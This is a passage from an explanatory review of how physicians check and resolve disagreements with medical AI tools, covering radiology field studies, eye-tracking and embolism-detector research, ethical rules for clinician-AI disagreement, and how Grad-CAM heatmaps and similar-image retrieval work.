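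The kind of uncertainty seems to have mattered more than the amount. Lung and breast radiologists were both very uncertain, but lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and an extra mark directly addressed that worry. Once they had found a nodule, they had fairly explicit criteria for judging how suspicious it was. Breast radiologists often found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it, and a mark without reasons did little to help them decide. The bone-age radiologists were fairly confident until the AI disagreed with them, so it often added to their uncertainty.

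Their opinions of the tools fit this pattern. The lung radiologists valued theirs so much that when it failed to load, one of them contacted a technician and put the scan aside while she waited. She knew it would occasionally find something real that she had missed. The breast radiologists had seen years of false alarms and thought the AI was rarely useful. They may have been right, since the researchers did not measure how accurate either tool was at this hospital. But the supplier had updated the breast tool many times, and radiologists who stop examining a tool's marks because they think little of it are less likely to notice if it improves.

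The available images best explain what happened in the bone-age department. A hand X-ray cannot show why 9 years 10 months is a better estimate than 9 years, whereas a CT scan can often show whether a mark is on a vessel. In the breast department, the images were sometimes good enough to settle a disagreement. Lebovitz describes a radiologist, Kyle, who was worried about a mass and asked his colleague Lola for her opinion. She thought it was benign and told him to zoom in on the patient's 2012 mammogram, where the mass already had a clear edge and a uniform shape. Kyle hesitated, went through the images again and agreed.

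Lola had given Kyle evidence about the patient that he could check himself, whereas the AI gave the breast radiologists a location but no such evidence. A tool that also pointed to the earlier mammogram might have made checking quicker, although the study could not test this.

Information about the model could also have helped in the bone-age department. The radiologists gave more weight to the finger bones than to the wrist and wondered whether the AI did the reverse. The algorithm could produce a map of the areas that most influenced its result, but the hospital had not installed that feature. If the map had highlighted the wrist, the radiologists might have understood the disagreement and had a reason to keep their own answer. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore recommend better explanations but warn that physicians also need the time and willingness to use them.

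Three departments are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed. The lung radiologists had useful images, a tool suited to their main worry, and a good opinion of that tool, all at once. To separate the factors, researchers would need to vary them one at a time, for example by giving the same radiologists different amounts of time to check the same marks.

### Where physicians look

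Watching radiologists at work shows which images they open, but not exactly where on the screen they look. In a think-aloud study, physicians describe their reasoning as they work. This can reveal why they accept or reject advice, but speaking takes mental effort and may change how they approach the task. Eye tracking records where they look without requiring them to speak, but it cannot show what they are thinking, and a radiologist can look straight at a nodule without recognising it.

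Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care physicians in the UK as they made decisions about treatment rather than diagnosis. Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an invented AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and could change their prescriptions. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

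The explanations described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, and which patient data and which three training examples had most influenced the AI. If physicians used explanations to catch bad advice, one might expect them to study the explanations more closely when the advice was unsafe.

Physicians' gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. That difference could easily have been due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real increase.

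The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but the extra attention they gave to explanations was too slight to clearly account for the difference. Their final doses of the blood-pressure drug were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from safe ones. For fluid, however, the distances were similar, at 155 ml per hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones.

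Nagendran and colleagues also measured how far each physician moved towards the AI's dose:

**Influence of the AI** = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

Suppose a physician first chooses 100 ml of fluid per hour and the AI recommends 300. If she changes her dose to 150, she has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation, so the AI's influence is 0.25. The researchers found no strong relationship between this measure and how often physicians looked at the AI screen. Physicians also did not look more at the explanations they later rated as more useful.

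The physicians may have concentrated more on the patient than on the AI, judging by how often they blinked. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the physicians blinked about 12 times a minute when looking at the mannequin, monitor and chart, compared with about 24 when looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations. But the published figures do not separate blinks before the AI's advice from blinks after it, so it is unclear whether physicians went back to the patient data to check the advice.

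The experiment was also a weak test of whether explanations can help physicians notice a mistake. For each patient, the explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so the researchers could not test whether a visibly poor explanation would have alerted the physicians. Because the unsafe doses were extreme, physicians may have recognised them without help. A more plausible mistake might have made them rely more on the explanations, which could have helped or misled them.

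Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI influenced non-clinicians more when it gave an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad. They may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. If physicians do the same, an explanation could increase over-reliance even when they hardly read it.

### How marks change a radiologist's search

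The AI's marks can also change how a radiologist searches the rest of the image. One lung radiologist in the 2019 paper displayed them only after finishing her own search, because otherwise "my eyes just pop straight to what they marked." A newer study measured this effect.

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves, and in 36 cases (20%) the boxes were wrong or missing. The radiologists saw the boxes from the start, then read the same X-rays without them at least two weeks later.

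When a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, the radiologists looked at that spot 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it than they did without the box. They also looked at more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray overall. Matsumoto and colleagues concluded that the boxes helped radiologists find a suspicious spot quickly and then check it thoroughly. But all three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them second, so some of the difference may have come from working faster the second time.

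The averages conceal a large difference between the radiologists:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reading time when a box was correct | 14.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Median share of the lungs viewed in those cases | 85.5% | 52.9% | 73.9% |
| Correct on 12 normal X-rays, without boxes | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Correct on the same 12, each with a false box | 11 | 2 | 10 |
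| Correct on 12 X-rays with a lesion, in the session without boxes | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct on the same 12 when the AI had missed the lesion and showed no box | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Radiologist 2 read much faster, viewed less of the lungs and did much worse when the AI was wrong. This would fit with her checking less and relying on the boxes more. But with only three radiologists, the link between speed and over-reliance could be a coincidence. The reading times also come only from cases with correct boxes, because the researchers did not analyse how the radiologists' gaze responded to false ones.

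A larger study of mammograms found a different search pattern. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI. Half of the mammograms had confirmed cancer. With the AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. In *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time* (2025), Iversen reports that they took no longer overall.

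Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. It is efficient if the AI directs attention to the right places, but a radiologist who spends less time on unmarked tissue may be more likely to miss a cancer that the AI also missed. The researchers raised the possibility of automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. In the chest X-ray study, by contrast, radiologists looked at more of the lungs when a box was present. Differences in the images, tools and displays could all have contributed, so neither pattern necessarily applies to every diagnostic AI.

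### Checking what a language model writes

Physicians have to check text from a language model differently. They may need to compare a statement about the patient with the medical record, and a statement about a disease with a guideline or study. A single paragraph can contain many such claims, so physicians cannot verify them all by looking in one place.

A citation can help a physician check an AI's answer, but she still has to find the relevant passage in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that health professionals may not have time for this. It tests language models instructed to answer clinical questions using a set of guidelines and to quote the supporting evidence within the answer. The best systems, including GPT-5.4, supplied exact supporting evidence for about 75% of their claims. At that rate, a physician reading an answer with eight claims would have to check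 about two of them some other way.

Software can also do some of the checking. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that compares generated text with the patient's electronic record and reports which parts the record supports. In tests on summaries of hospital stays, its results closely matched clinicians' judgments. This could save a physician from searching through a long record, but a statement that matches the record may still be wrong because the record itself is wrong. Accurate findings also do not establish a diagnosis, since a patient with a confirmed fever and cough may not have pneumonia.

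Both papers evaluated software rather than physicians. They show that software can put the evidence closer to the claim, but not whether a busy physician would read the quotation, notice what it leaves out or return to the patient's record when something seemed wrong.

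## What happens when the physician and the model disagree

Rechecking a case does not always settle a disagreement. Dr. D, the radiologist whose bone-age estimate differed from the AI's, found nothing new on a second look and kept her own estimate. She could instead have adopted the AI's estimate, combined the two, gathered more evidence or asked a colleague.

A physician needs different information to justify each of these choices. Suppose a radiologist is checking a CT scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. She sees no clot, but the AI flags one.

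| Resolution | What she does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Reports no embolism | She can see what misled the AI, such as a blur from the patient's breathing, or she knows that it is usually wrong in disagreements like this one |
| Adopt | Reports an embolism | She looks again and sees the clot, or she knows that the AI is usually right in disagreements like this one |
| Combine | Reports a possible small clot and says how unsure she is | Both readings carry some information, and an answer in between makes medical sense |
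| Gather more evidence | Opens an earlier scan or suggests another test | The result could change the decision, and the patient can safely wait for it |
| Ask a colleague | Has a second radiologist read the scan | The colleague has the right expertise and is available in time |

A physician who disagrees with the AI can't decide whether to override it or adopt its answer from its overall accuracy alone. In the earlier example of two physicians, the AI was right in 82.5% of all cases at the first hospital, but in only 69% of the disagreements. At the second hospital, it was right in 38% of the disagreements (25 of 65). A physician who always adopted the AI's answer when they disagreed would do well at the first hospital and badly at the second.

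The consequences of a mistake matter too. An untreated embolism can kill, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding in a patient who doesn't need them, so a radiologist who thinks the AI is probably wrong may still have good reason to suggest another test.

### Disagreements over pulmonary embolism

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied how often radiologists disagreed with an AI embolism detector in routine work. It covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at a US academic health system read between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022, and its results were available for 53,880 scans. It is therefore an older tool, a neural network trained on more than 15,000 scans, and its core functions stayed the same throughout.

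The AI gave a yes-or-no answer. When it detected an embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert. The alert included the slice with the suspected clot and a heatmap over the suspicious area. But the radiologist had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the AI mostly served as a second reader.

The radiologist's final report agreed with the AI on 96.7% of scans. The AI alone reported an embolism on 1.7%, and the radiologist alone did on 1.6%. On average across radiologists, the final report matched 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones.

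However, the gap could reflect how rare embolisms are. Physicians disagreed with the AI on about 940 scans where it reported an embolism and about 850 where it didn't. These counts are similar, but the AI reported an embolism on only about one scan in ten, so the rate of disagreement was much higher for its positive results. Two radiologists who read the same scans without seeing each other's answers would produce a similar gap.

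The study also counts only disagreements that lasted until the final report. A radiologist who missed a clot, saw the alert and changed her mind counts as having agreed with the AI all along. The two-answer experiments described earlier would record that change, but hospital records usually do not.

In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the embolisms that the AI reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider that the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, may have become less critical when checking its results, or may have agreed more often because they feared liability for a missed embolism. RAIR and RSR could help separate these explanations, but the researchers could calculate neither because they did not know the radiologists' first answers or which diagnoses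 were correct.

Some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms the AI reported, and others almost none. Part of this variation is probably chance, because the 44 radiologists with the fewest scans had only 300 AI-assisted scans among them, in which the AI reported an average of less than one embolism per radiologist. Women rejected 11.6% of the AI's positive results and men 18.0%, but the researchers compared so many characteristics that this difference could also be due to chance. Rejection rates did not differ clearly by experience or time of day.

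### Do engaged radiologists check more critically?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used the software's record of mouse movements to measure radiologists' engagement with the AI's evidence. They defined a radiologist's engagement rate as the share of embolism alerts for which she moved the pointer over the AI's key image before signing her report, then divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this rate.

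| Group | Average engagement rate | AI-reported embolisms that the radiologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Least engaged | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Third | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Most engaged | 44.5% | 19.2% |

The least and most engaged groups rejected the AI's finding about equally often, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest they had different reasons. The least engaged may have skipped the alerts and relied on their own judgment ("passive bypass"), while the most engaged may have studied the AI's evidence and found mistakes in it ("active vetting"). The third group may have used the AI mainly for confirmation.

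This is plausible, but the measure is too crude to establish it. The software logged every hover as exactly one minute, so the log can't distinguish a glance from a careful inspection. A radiologist who never hovered over the preview may still have examined the suspicious artery on the full scan, much as the lung radiologists in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues examined marked spots.

The engagement rates are also measured per radiologist, not per decision. Even the most engaged group skipped the preview on more than half of their alerts, and some or all of their rejections could have come from those alerts. A better test would compare alerts where a radiologist hovered over the preview with alerts where the same radiologist did not. If engaged radiologists reject findings because they study the evidence, they should reject findings more often when they hover, especially incorrect ones.

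The radiologists' reporting times give little support to the idea of careful vetting. For scans with a reported embolism, the typical radiologist took 17.0 minutes to finalize the report when they hovered and 18.2 minutes when they didn't. But these times may include interruptions and other work, which could easily mask a slightly longer inspection.

The differences between the groups are also somewhat uncertain (p = 0.029). Each group contained only 38 or 39 radiologists, and the averages gave a radiologist with a few alerts as much weight as one with hundreds. Radiologists with few alerts are the most likely to fall in the top or bottom group by chance.

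Even if the two groups did behave as the researchers suggest, the second did not necessarily make better decisions. A radiologist can correctly dismiss a false alarm without opening the preview, and another can study a heatmap at length and wrongly decide that a real clot is a false alarm.

### What happened at the next scan

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The rate was 7.2% among patients whose radiologist had disagreed with the AI, compared with 3.7% among the others.

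Most of this increase came from one kind of disagreement. When the radiologist had reported an embolism and the AI had not, 9.4% of patients had another scan, compared with about 5%, judging from the published percentages, when the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding. Physicians may have ordered the extra scans to resolve their doubts, but patients diagnosed with an embolism also receive treatment and monitoring, which can lead to another scan whatever the AI reported.

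Among patients who had a second scan within 30 days, the second result was disputed for 20.3% of those whose first result was disputed and 6.6% of those whose first result was not. The 20.3% figure is imprecise because it represents only about 15 of 74 patients. It also does not mean that a fifth of all disagreements continued, since more than nine in ten patients with a disputed result had no second scan in that period.

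The two kinds of disagreement also had different outcomes on the second scan. In about 48 of the 74 patients, only the radiologist had reported an embolism on the first scan. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no embolism in 54% of these patients and both found one in 15%. The radiologist alone reported one again in the other 31%. In the remaining 26 or so patients, the AI had reported an embolism on the first scan and the radiologist had rejected the finding. On the second scan, both found no embolism in 65% of these patients and both found one in 31%. The AI alone did not report an embolism again in any of them.

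The radiologists may have been right in the 54%, because a clot can dissolve within a month of successful treatment. When both readers found an embolism that the radiologist had earlier rejected, she may have missed it the first time, or a new clot may have formed. When both found nothing the second time, the AI may have raised a false alarm, or a small clot may have cleared without treatment.

The patients who returned are also unlikely to be typical, since many probably had continuing symptoms or a new reason for concern. The radiologist who read the second scan may have seen the first report. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many patients this analysis covers. The main text says 35,896, but a caption to the same results says 84,640, which includes people scanned before the hospitals had the AI.

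Death rates also cannot show whether the physician or the AI was right. The share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan was 4.3% before the AI was introduced and 5.1% afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call mortality roughly unchanged, although chance would not readily explain the rise. The rise is not evidence that the AI caused harm, because the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and more emergency scans.

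Researchers could find out who was right by asking a panel of specialists to review the disputed scans without telling them which answer came from the AI. Without such a review, the embolism study shows how often radiologists overrode the AI, but not whether they were right to do so.

### Accepting part of the advice

The embolism detector gave a yes-or-no answer, so researchers could classify each final report as agreeing or disagreeing with it. Treatment advice often has several parts, and a clinician can accept some and reject others. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians, deciding how to treat sepsis.

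The AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It was trained on the records of 18,143 patients, whom it sorted into 750 groups by vital signs and laboratory results. For each group, it estimated which of 25 combinations of doses would most reduce deaths. No one knew how often its advice was right, because the records could not show what would have happened to a patient given a different treatment.

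Each clinician thought aloud while assessing data from four real patients. The first case came without AI, the second with a written recommendation, and the third with a chart of the five measurements that most influenced how the AI had grouped the patient. The fourth came with a chart that ranked alternative treatments and showed how often clinicians had used them. The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

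The clinicians responded in four ways. Seven never let the AI influence their decisions, although it made some of them less sure of those decisions. Three either followed the AI completely or ignored it, depending on how uncertain they were. Two accepted at least part of its advice every time. The largest group, 12 clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They ignored the AI in half of their 36 decisions, but in others they took one part of the advice and left or changed the rest.

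One clinician agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give those too. Another thought the proposed vasopressor dose was reasonable but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug if the patient did not respond within a couple of hours. Delaying part of the advice this way also produces new evidence, because the patient's response to fluids helps show whether the drug is needed.

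Many physicians wanted evidence that the AI did not have. Eleven mentioned bedside checks, such as an ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. One said that if the AI disagreed about how much fluid to give, they would do these tests and decide from the results. The experiment did not allow such tests, so physicians probably made fewer attempts to gather evidence than they would in a real intensive-care unit.

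Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation closest to appropriate reliance, since the clinicians who negotiated recognized several reasonable treatments and had specific reasons for rejecting parts of the AI's advice. But a compromise can be worse than either the clinician's plan or the AI's, because an AI that recommends a vasopressor without fluid has not estimated what happens when the clinician adds fluid.

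Some evidence suggests that the AI's advice changed clinicians' decisions without making them match its own. Clinicians chose the same combination as most of the senior physicians 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior physicians' choice, only six matched the AI completely. These differences were not statistically significant, and nobody knows which treatments would have been best.

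Explanations changed clinicians' opinions of the AI more than their decisions. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive, when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw the recommendation alone. But they chose the exact combination the AI recommended about 42% of the time whether or not the recommendation came with an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

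These findings apply to diagnosis only in part. Whether an embolism is present is a yes-or-no question, but in other cases a radiologist can accept part of the model's assessment. She can agree that a tumour is present but disagree about its stage, or agree that a lung nodule is real but choose a different follow-up interval. A study that records only acceptance or rejection would miss this partial influence.

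### Three rules for resolving disagreements

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, sort the general rules some ethicists have proposed for physicians into three approaches: defer to the AI, let the clinician overrule it, or seek a second human opinion. They test all three on an invented case. A 75-year-old has a small pulmonary embolism, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while Dr. Parker prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. As in the sepsis study, the disagreement is about treatment, and the diagnosis is not in dispute.

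Bjerring and Busch (2021) argued that a physician who wants the most accurate answer should follow an AI that draws on more knowledge than she has, although they worried that this would conflict with patient-centred care. Grote and Berens (2020) considered a dermatologist and an AI that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They thought deferring could seem reasonable because the AI had probably learned from several experts, but that it was hard to judge how much weight to give its diagnosis without knowing how the AI reached it.

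Pozzi and colleagues object to deferring to the model, arguing that researchers often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI and that deference could lead to over-reliance. Deference also ignores what only the physician knows. Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. She must also be able to justify the treatment to the patient, which is difficult if her only reason is that the AI recommended it.

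The objection about missing information is strong for treatment but weaker for some diagnoses. If a radiologist and an AI have only the same scan, and the AI has proved more accurate in disagreements at her hospital, she has less reason to prefer her own reading. Pozzi and colleagues accept that an AI's result can sometimes stand alone, as in screening eye photographs for diabetic damage, but regard such cases as exceptions.

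One option is to let the clinician overrule the model. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association call for similar powers in their guidance. Pozzi and colleagues object that such documents do not specify when overruling is appropriate, so a physician who distrusts algorithms may reject good advice. She may also miss a compromise. For example, Dr. Parker might choose a short course of blood thinner instead of no treatment after seeing the AI's recommendation.

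Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 2015 roller coaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerized safety system. They acknowledge that few researchers have documented patients being harmed because a clinician overruled correct AI advice, and that this approach does not require physicians to overrule the AI every time. A right to overrule gives Dr. Parker the final decision but does not ensure that Dr. Parker will use it well.

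Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that another physician should give an opinion if an AI contradicts the first physician's diagnosis. Two physicians can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility, which a physician cannot do with an AI. In Dr. Parker's case, though, the wait could harm the patient. The second physician may also suggest a third treatment, and has their own biases and limits.

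Another weakness of Kempt and Nagel's rule is that it requires no second opinion when the physician and the AI agree. Jongsma and Sand questioned treating agreement and disagreement differently in a 2022 commentary, and they repeat the point in the 2026 paper, which they co-authored. If nobody knows in advance whether the physician or the AI is right, cases where they agree need scrutiny too.

The number of extra opinions would depend heavily on the tool. In the embolism study, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on about one scan in 30, so a second reading of each disputed scan might be manageable. But the hurried breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed disagreed with their AI far too often to ask a colleague every time.

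### The case against a single rule

Pozzi and colleagues reject a single standard procedure for all disagreements. They recommend first finding out why the physician and the AI disagree. The two may have used different evidence, weighed the same evidence differently or aimed at different outcomes. In the hypothetical case, the AI's advice is meant to prevent another clot and Dr. Parker's is meant to prevent bleeding, so either could be considered cautious.

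The right response depends on the source of the disagreement. If the AI lacks an important fact, the physician can take that fact into account when judging its advice. If a test result is doubtful, she can repeat the test. If the disagreement is about which risk matters more, she can ask the patient. Pozzi and colleagues also suggest changing a dose, pausing treatment until the diagnosis is clearer, or referring the patient to another specialist. They argue that a disagreement can be useful because it reveals uncertainty that might otherwise go unnoticed.

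This approach fits the bedside checks and partial acceptance in the sepsis study better than a fixed rule does. But a busy physician may not have time to trace each disagreement to its source, or may be unable to if the AI gives no reasons. The approach also does not show that compromises are safe. A short course of blood thinner may protect Dr. Parker's patient less than full treatment while still adding a risk of bleeding.

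A hospital also needs a default way to handle the many disagreements that nobody has time to analyse. Pozzi and colleagues present no data showing that their approach would lead to better decisions than an alternative such as a second opinion on every disputed embolism. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open how to identify the disagreements that need resolving and whether to tell patients about them.

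### What an explanation adds under each rule

If the physician must defer, an explanation cannot change her decision. She adopts the AI's answer because of its record, so she needs to know how often the AI is right when it contradicts physicians on similar patients. A faithful explanation could still help her tell the patient where the advice came from. But if she uses the explanation to decide whether this case is an exception, she is no longer strictly deferring.

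An explanation matters more when the physician can overrule the AI, because it may help her decide when to do so. A heatmap centred on an artifact outside the lung would be a good reason to doubt the AI's diagnosis. But an explanation can also make sound advice look wrong. One clinician in the sepsis study rejected a recommendation because they could not see why low blood urea would favour fluids over a vasopressor. The explanation, a chart, showed how the AI had grouped the patient but not why it recommended fluids for that group, so the clinician may have rejected the advice because the chart was incomplete.

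When a physician asks a colleague for a second opinion, the AI's explanation can show the colleague where to look, but it also makes the colleague's opinion less independent. If both physicians see the same persuasive heatmap, it may mislead them both. The colleague could avoid this by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result or the first physician's, although that takes longer than checking one marked spot.

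Under the approach that Pozzi and colleagues favour, the most useful explanation would show why the physician and the AI disagree. Another clinician in the sepsis study had assumed that the AI's advice depended on central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart), but the chart attributed it to a change in blood urea. Knowing this, a physician can ask whether the AI failed to account for an important measurement or used information she missed. An AI that writes out where its assessment differs from hers could make this comparison easier.

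Pozzi and colleagues do not expect explanations to solve the problem, since explanations may not improve understanding or may give a false sense of justification. They suggest that evidence of the AI's reliability could help physicians judge its advice even when they cannot see how it works. Neither explanations nor evidence of reliability would be enough for Dr. Parker, who also has to ask how much risk of bleeding the patient would accept to prevent another clot.

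## Heatmaps, marked regions and similar images

When a physician and an AI disagree about a scan or an X-ray, the AI's explanation is often an image, such as a heatmap laid over the scan, a box around the suspected finding, or a scan from another patient with the same diagnosis. What the physician can learn from the image depends on how the software produces it.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

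*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) described what became one of the best-known ways to make a heatmap. The method works on convolutional neural networks, which many image-reading tools use. These networks pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned visual pattern appears in each part of the image. The network then combines the feature maps into a score for each possible answer, such as pneumonia.

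To explain the pneumonia score, Grad-CAM takes five steps:

1. For every position in every feature map, it calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the number there rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
2. It averages the gradients across each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, position by position.
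4. It replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

In symbols, y is the score for pneumonia, Aₖ is feature map number k, αₖ is its weight, and Z is the number of positions in the grid:

**αₖ** = (1 ÷ Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

**Heatmap** = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ)

Here is an invented example with two feature maps and only four positions. If the gradients for the first map are 1, 2, 2 and 3, its weight is 2. The second map has a weight of −1, because the pattern it detects counts against pneumonia.

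| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1, hazy white areas (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature map 2, sharp edges (weight −1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total | −3 | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| Heatmap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The lower right of the X-ray would appear red and the upper right faintly red. The map leaves out the two negative totals, so the physician cannot see what counted against pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, and found that keeping them made the maps less accurate at locating an object.

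Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and nobody has given them labels such as "hazy white areas". The grid is also coarse, measuring 14 by 14 squares in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each square would be 2.5 cm across, far larger than a 7 mm nodule. The smooth colours on the screen come from enlarging the grid and add no detail.

Software can turn a heatmap into a marked region. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every part of the map above 15% of its peak value and drew a box around the largest connected area. In tests on a standard collection of everyday photographs, the network's first answer was wrong for 30.4% of the photographs, and the answer, the box or both were wrong for 56.5%. Many medical detectors instead learn from scans that experts have marked, and they draw boxes as part of their answer.

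### The right place and the wrong diagnosis

Suppose an X-ray shows a hazy white patch at the lower right and the AI reports pneumonia, but the patch is actually collapsed lung, which can also look white. The heatmap correctly highlights the patch even though the diagnosis is wrong. A physician hesitating between pneumonia and a collapse was already looking at the patch, so the heatmap doesn't help her choose.

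The software could make a second map for "collapse", but that map might well highlight the same patch, because competing diagnoses often concern the same shadow. By contrast, Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated their method on a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the map for each animal covers a different part of the picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues noted that a Grad-CAM heatmap located the cat in a photograph but didn't make clear why the network called it a "tiger cat". They combined Grad-CAM with a finer-grained method that brought out the animal's stripes, ears and eyes. A physician would similarly want to see which features of a highlighted patch of lung favour pneumonia over a collapse.

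The map cannot provide this because Grad-CAM adds all the feature maps together, and the sum doesn't show which of them contributed. In the example, the 6 in the lower right came mainly from a hazy white area. It could just as well have come from another feature with a weight of 3 and a value of 2, such as the wire of a heart monitor lying across the chest. If the sickest patients in the training data often wore monitors, the network may have learned to associate the wire with pneumonia. The physician would see the same red patch over the lower lung and could easily take it as a sign that the AI had found the disease.

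A shortcut of this kind is easier to notice when the irrelevant feature lies far from the lungs. But some irrelevant features, such as an X-ray machine's contrast settings, affect the entire image, so a network that responds to them may still produce a map centred on the lungs.

### How software finds similar images

A system that retrieves similar images starts with an archive of scans from patients whose diagnosis is known. It runs each scan through a neural network and stores the list of numbers that one of the last layers produces. When a new scan arrives, the system produces a list for it in the same way, compares it with the stored lists and displays the closest matches with their diagnoses. One common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

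**Similarity** = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. If the new scan has the list (2, 1), an archived scan with (4, 2) has a similarity of 1, the maximum, and one with (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.8. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Unlike a heatmap, retrieved images show the physician other patients with confirmed diagnoses. If eight of the ten closest matches had pneumonia and two had a collapsed lung, she learns that the network can rate scans of the two conditions as similar, and she can compare her patient with both groups. The proportion of matches with pneumonia also depends on how many cases of each disease the archive contains, so it is not the probability that her patient has pneumonia. The network may also have matched the scans because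 they show a monitor wire.

If the system shows only similar images from patients who had the diagnosis it suggests, every comparison favours that diagnosis. A physician trying to catch a mistake would learn more from a similar scan from a patient with a different diagnosis.

Some systems instead show a prototype, a typical image of the suggested disease. Researchers call this a global explanation because it describes how the AI recognises the disease in general. A heatmap or box is a local explanation because it concerns one patient's image.

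### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

If a heatmap can expose a shortcut, it should do so most easily when it highlights a plainly irrelevant area. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomized vignette study with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and saw their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause.

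Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, another of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of at least 30, and a third of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diseases were standard.

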